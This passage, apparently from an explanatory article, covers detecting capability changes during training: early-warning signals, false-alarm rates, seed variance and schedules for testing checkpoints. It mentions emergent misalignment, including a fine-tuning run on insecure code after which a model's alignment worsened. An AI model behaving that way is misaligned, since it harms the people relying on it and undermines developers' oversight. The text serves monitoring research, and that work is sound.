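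Yang also tried using the ratio to detect training problems in image models that learn without labels. When Yang removed one of the safeguards against collapse, β/β_c departed from its healthy-run value at epoch 2, while accuracy departed only at epoch 10. The model ended with an accuracy of 25%, compared with 55% for the healthy run. Training with much smaller batches also shifted the ratio at epoch 2, but that model ended at 70%, so a similar early signal came before both a failure and an improvement. Yang ran each condition only once, chose the thresholds afterwards, and notes that measuring false alarms would take runs with many seeds.

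Early measurements were more informative about which features would develop well. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity down into many separate features. Yang scored each feature by how consistently it responded to one part of speech, such as nouns. Features that ranked in the top tenth after 1,000 of 20,000 training steps had an average final score of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for those in the bottom tenth. Scores from the first 200 steps, before the transition, had no detectable predictive value, so in this case a forecast became possible only after the transition had begun.

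### Losses that begin to move together

Hennick and Corlouer (2026) proposed a signal called the spectral heat capacity, which the post *early warning signals for capabilities during training* explains. The method records the loss on each example in a fixed probe set at regular intervals. It then uses a sliding window of recent readings to compute the covariance matrix, which describes how the losses vary together. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of this matrix's eigenvalues.

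The reasoning is that a new ability affects many examples at once. When the optimizer starts moving in a direction that matters to all of them, their losses should rise and fall together, possibly before the average loss drops. For example, if n losses each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the spectral heat capacity is

(n − 1)ρ².

With 100 examples, this gives about 1 at a correlation of 0.1 and 25 at a correlation of 0.5.

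Other changes can also raise it. Doubling the size of every fluctuation multiplies it by 16 without making the losses more correlated, so a change in the learning rate that enlarges the fluctuations could look like a warning. With 100 examples and only 20 readings in the window, even independent losses of variance 1 give a value of about 5. A reader of the post asked whether gradual learning would make one eigenvalue dominate. It could, because losses that fall steadily over the same window are correlated.

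According to the post, the signal worked with almost no tuning in deep linear networks, grokking, induction-head formation and emergent misalignment. This is a wider range of cases than for the commutator defect. But almost all the tests used known transitions, so the researchers knew in advance where a spike should appear and which examples to include.

According to the post, probe examples are harder to choose for larger models. If a new ability affects one example in a thousand, a random probe set of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no affected examples, and less than a 2% chance of containing the two or more needed to show joint movement. For emergent misalignment, the probe set has to include questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data, and choosing them requires some idea of what might go wrong.

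### Why a jump can come without slowing

Slower recovery may give no warning of a first-order transition, because the old valley doesn't have to flatten first. A landscape in which there is little slowing before the jump is

S(m) = (r/2)m² − m⁴ + ½m⁶.

When r is 1, the valleys at m = −1, 0 and +1 are equally deep, and as r falls further the lowest point jumps from m = 0 to m = ±1. The recovery time at m = 0 is proportional to 1/r, so it only doubles as r falls from 2 to 1. Noise can therefore carry the system over the ridge between valleys before recovery slows much.

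*Early warning signals for capabilities during training* suggests that in some of these cases one could detect the new state just as it begins to form. This gives less warning than slowing would. The paper also suggests that the spectral heat capacity can detect an optimizer turning into a narrow valley, because the losses become coordinated before the network has moved far along the valley. The argument is plausible, but it requires a measurable interval between the turn and the change in behaviour.

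### How many alarms are real

Most checks during a long training run will come when no important change is about to happen, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose a developer checks a signal 1,000 times, a change follows 20 of the checks, and the signal gives a warning at 18 of those 20. False alarms will outnumber correct warnings if the signal also gives a warning at more than 18 of the other 980 checks, which is a false-alarm rate of about 1.8%.

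| False-alarm rate per quiet check | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 16% |
| 1% | 10 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 95% |

Whether 16% is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. An alarm that only prompts an extra test can be useful even if it is usually wrong, but one that stops an expensive run needs to be much more reliable.

Establishing a low false-alarm rate takes many runs. If a signal gives no alarms in six control runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% per run, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5% or more takes 59 control runs without an alarm. The controls should also fit their training data and last as long as the other runs, since a longer run has more chances to produce an alarm.

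### The same model size with different seeds

A forecaster can train smaller models and extrapolate from them instead of watching a signal during one run. But a single run at each size can be misleading. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested whether models trained on addition with many random seeds could handle longer sums than those in training. At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. As a result, the ability appeared abruptly as model size increased for some seeds and improved smoothly for others.

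Suppose every model scores either 10% or 90%, and the chance of a high score at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises steadily from 18% to 82%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from low scores to high ones, and the size at which it appears depends largely on luck. The chance of a high score, rather than the jump or the average, describes what a larger model will do.

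Estimating that chance takes several runs at each size. If one run in ten acquires an ability, there is a 59% chance that none of five pilot runs will. A developer who then trains one large model still knows only the probability that it will acquire the ability. How much the seed matters depends on the ability, and it made little difference to when induction heads formed.

A smooth loss curve doesn't remove this uncertainty. Two models could have nearly the same loss on sums of the lengths they trained on, yet differ completely on longer ones, because the training loss doesn't cover longer sums. A forecast of that loss can help an engineer notice that a run has gone wrong or decide how much more training is worthwhile, but it can't show which cluster a model will join unless the clusters also differ on the training data.

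### How often to test

If no reliable signal is available, developers have to test the behaviour directly. Suppose a change takes 200 steps and they run a test every 1,000. The chance that a test falls within the change is one in five. Otherwise, the results go straight from the old behaviour to the new one, and the change looks instantaneous however it actually unfolded. On average, the next test comes 500 steps after the change is complete.

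Developers would have to test at least every 200 steps to be sure of catching the change midway, and about every 67 steps to get three results during it. The table shows the extra computation needed if one round of tests takes as much as 50 training steps.

| Steps between tests | Tests during a 200-step change | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 or 1 | 5% |
| 200 | 1 | 25% |
| 67 | about 3 | 75% |

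Developers can locate a change in behaviour with fewer tests if they save checkpoints more often than they test them. For example, they could test every 1,000 steps and save a checkpoint every 10. If a result changed, they could test the checkpoint halfway between the last two tests, then the one halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on. About seven extra tests would locate the change to within 10 steps. This works only if the behaviour changes once and stays changed. It can't prevent the change, but it gives developers an earlier checkpoint from which to retrain with different data.

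The number of answers in each test also matters. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, a test of 400 answers will almost certainly find at least one. If the rate is 0.1%, the test will find none 67% of the time. Testing more often makes up for a small test only if developers combine the results from neighbouring checkpoints.

Spacing tests in proportion to the training so far, for example at every doubling of the number of tokens, covers early changes such as the formation of induction heads well, but covers later changes poorly. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, the last two tests would be 500 billion tokens apart, and a change that takes 10 billion tokens could start and finish between them.

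A warning signal could show developers when to test more often, even if it can't predict when the change will happen. The amount of extra testing depends on the lead time between the alarm and the change, which varied widely across the SCAN runs. Testing every 50 steps after each alarm would have taken 16 rounds in the run with the shortest lead time and 2,240 in the run with the longest.

Fine-tuning needs a different schedule because the run can be short. In Schreiber and Goldstein's 40-step run on insecure code, alignment began to worsen after step 8, so even a test every 10 steps would have missed the onset. For a run this short, developers can save every checkpoint and test them all before releasing the model, instead of relying on a single test at the gradient-norm peak.
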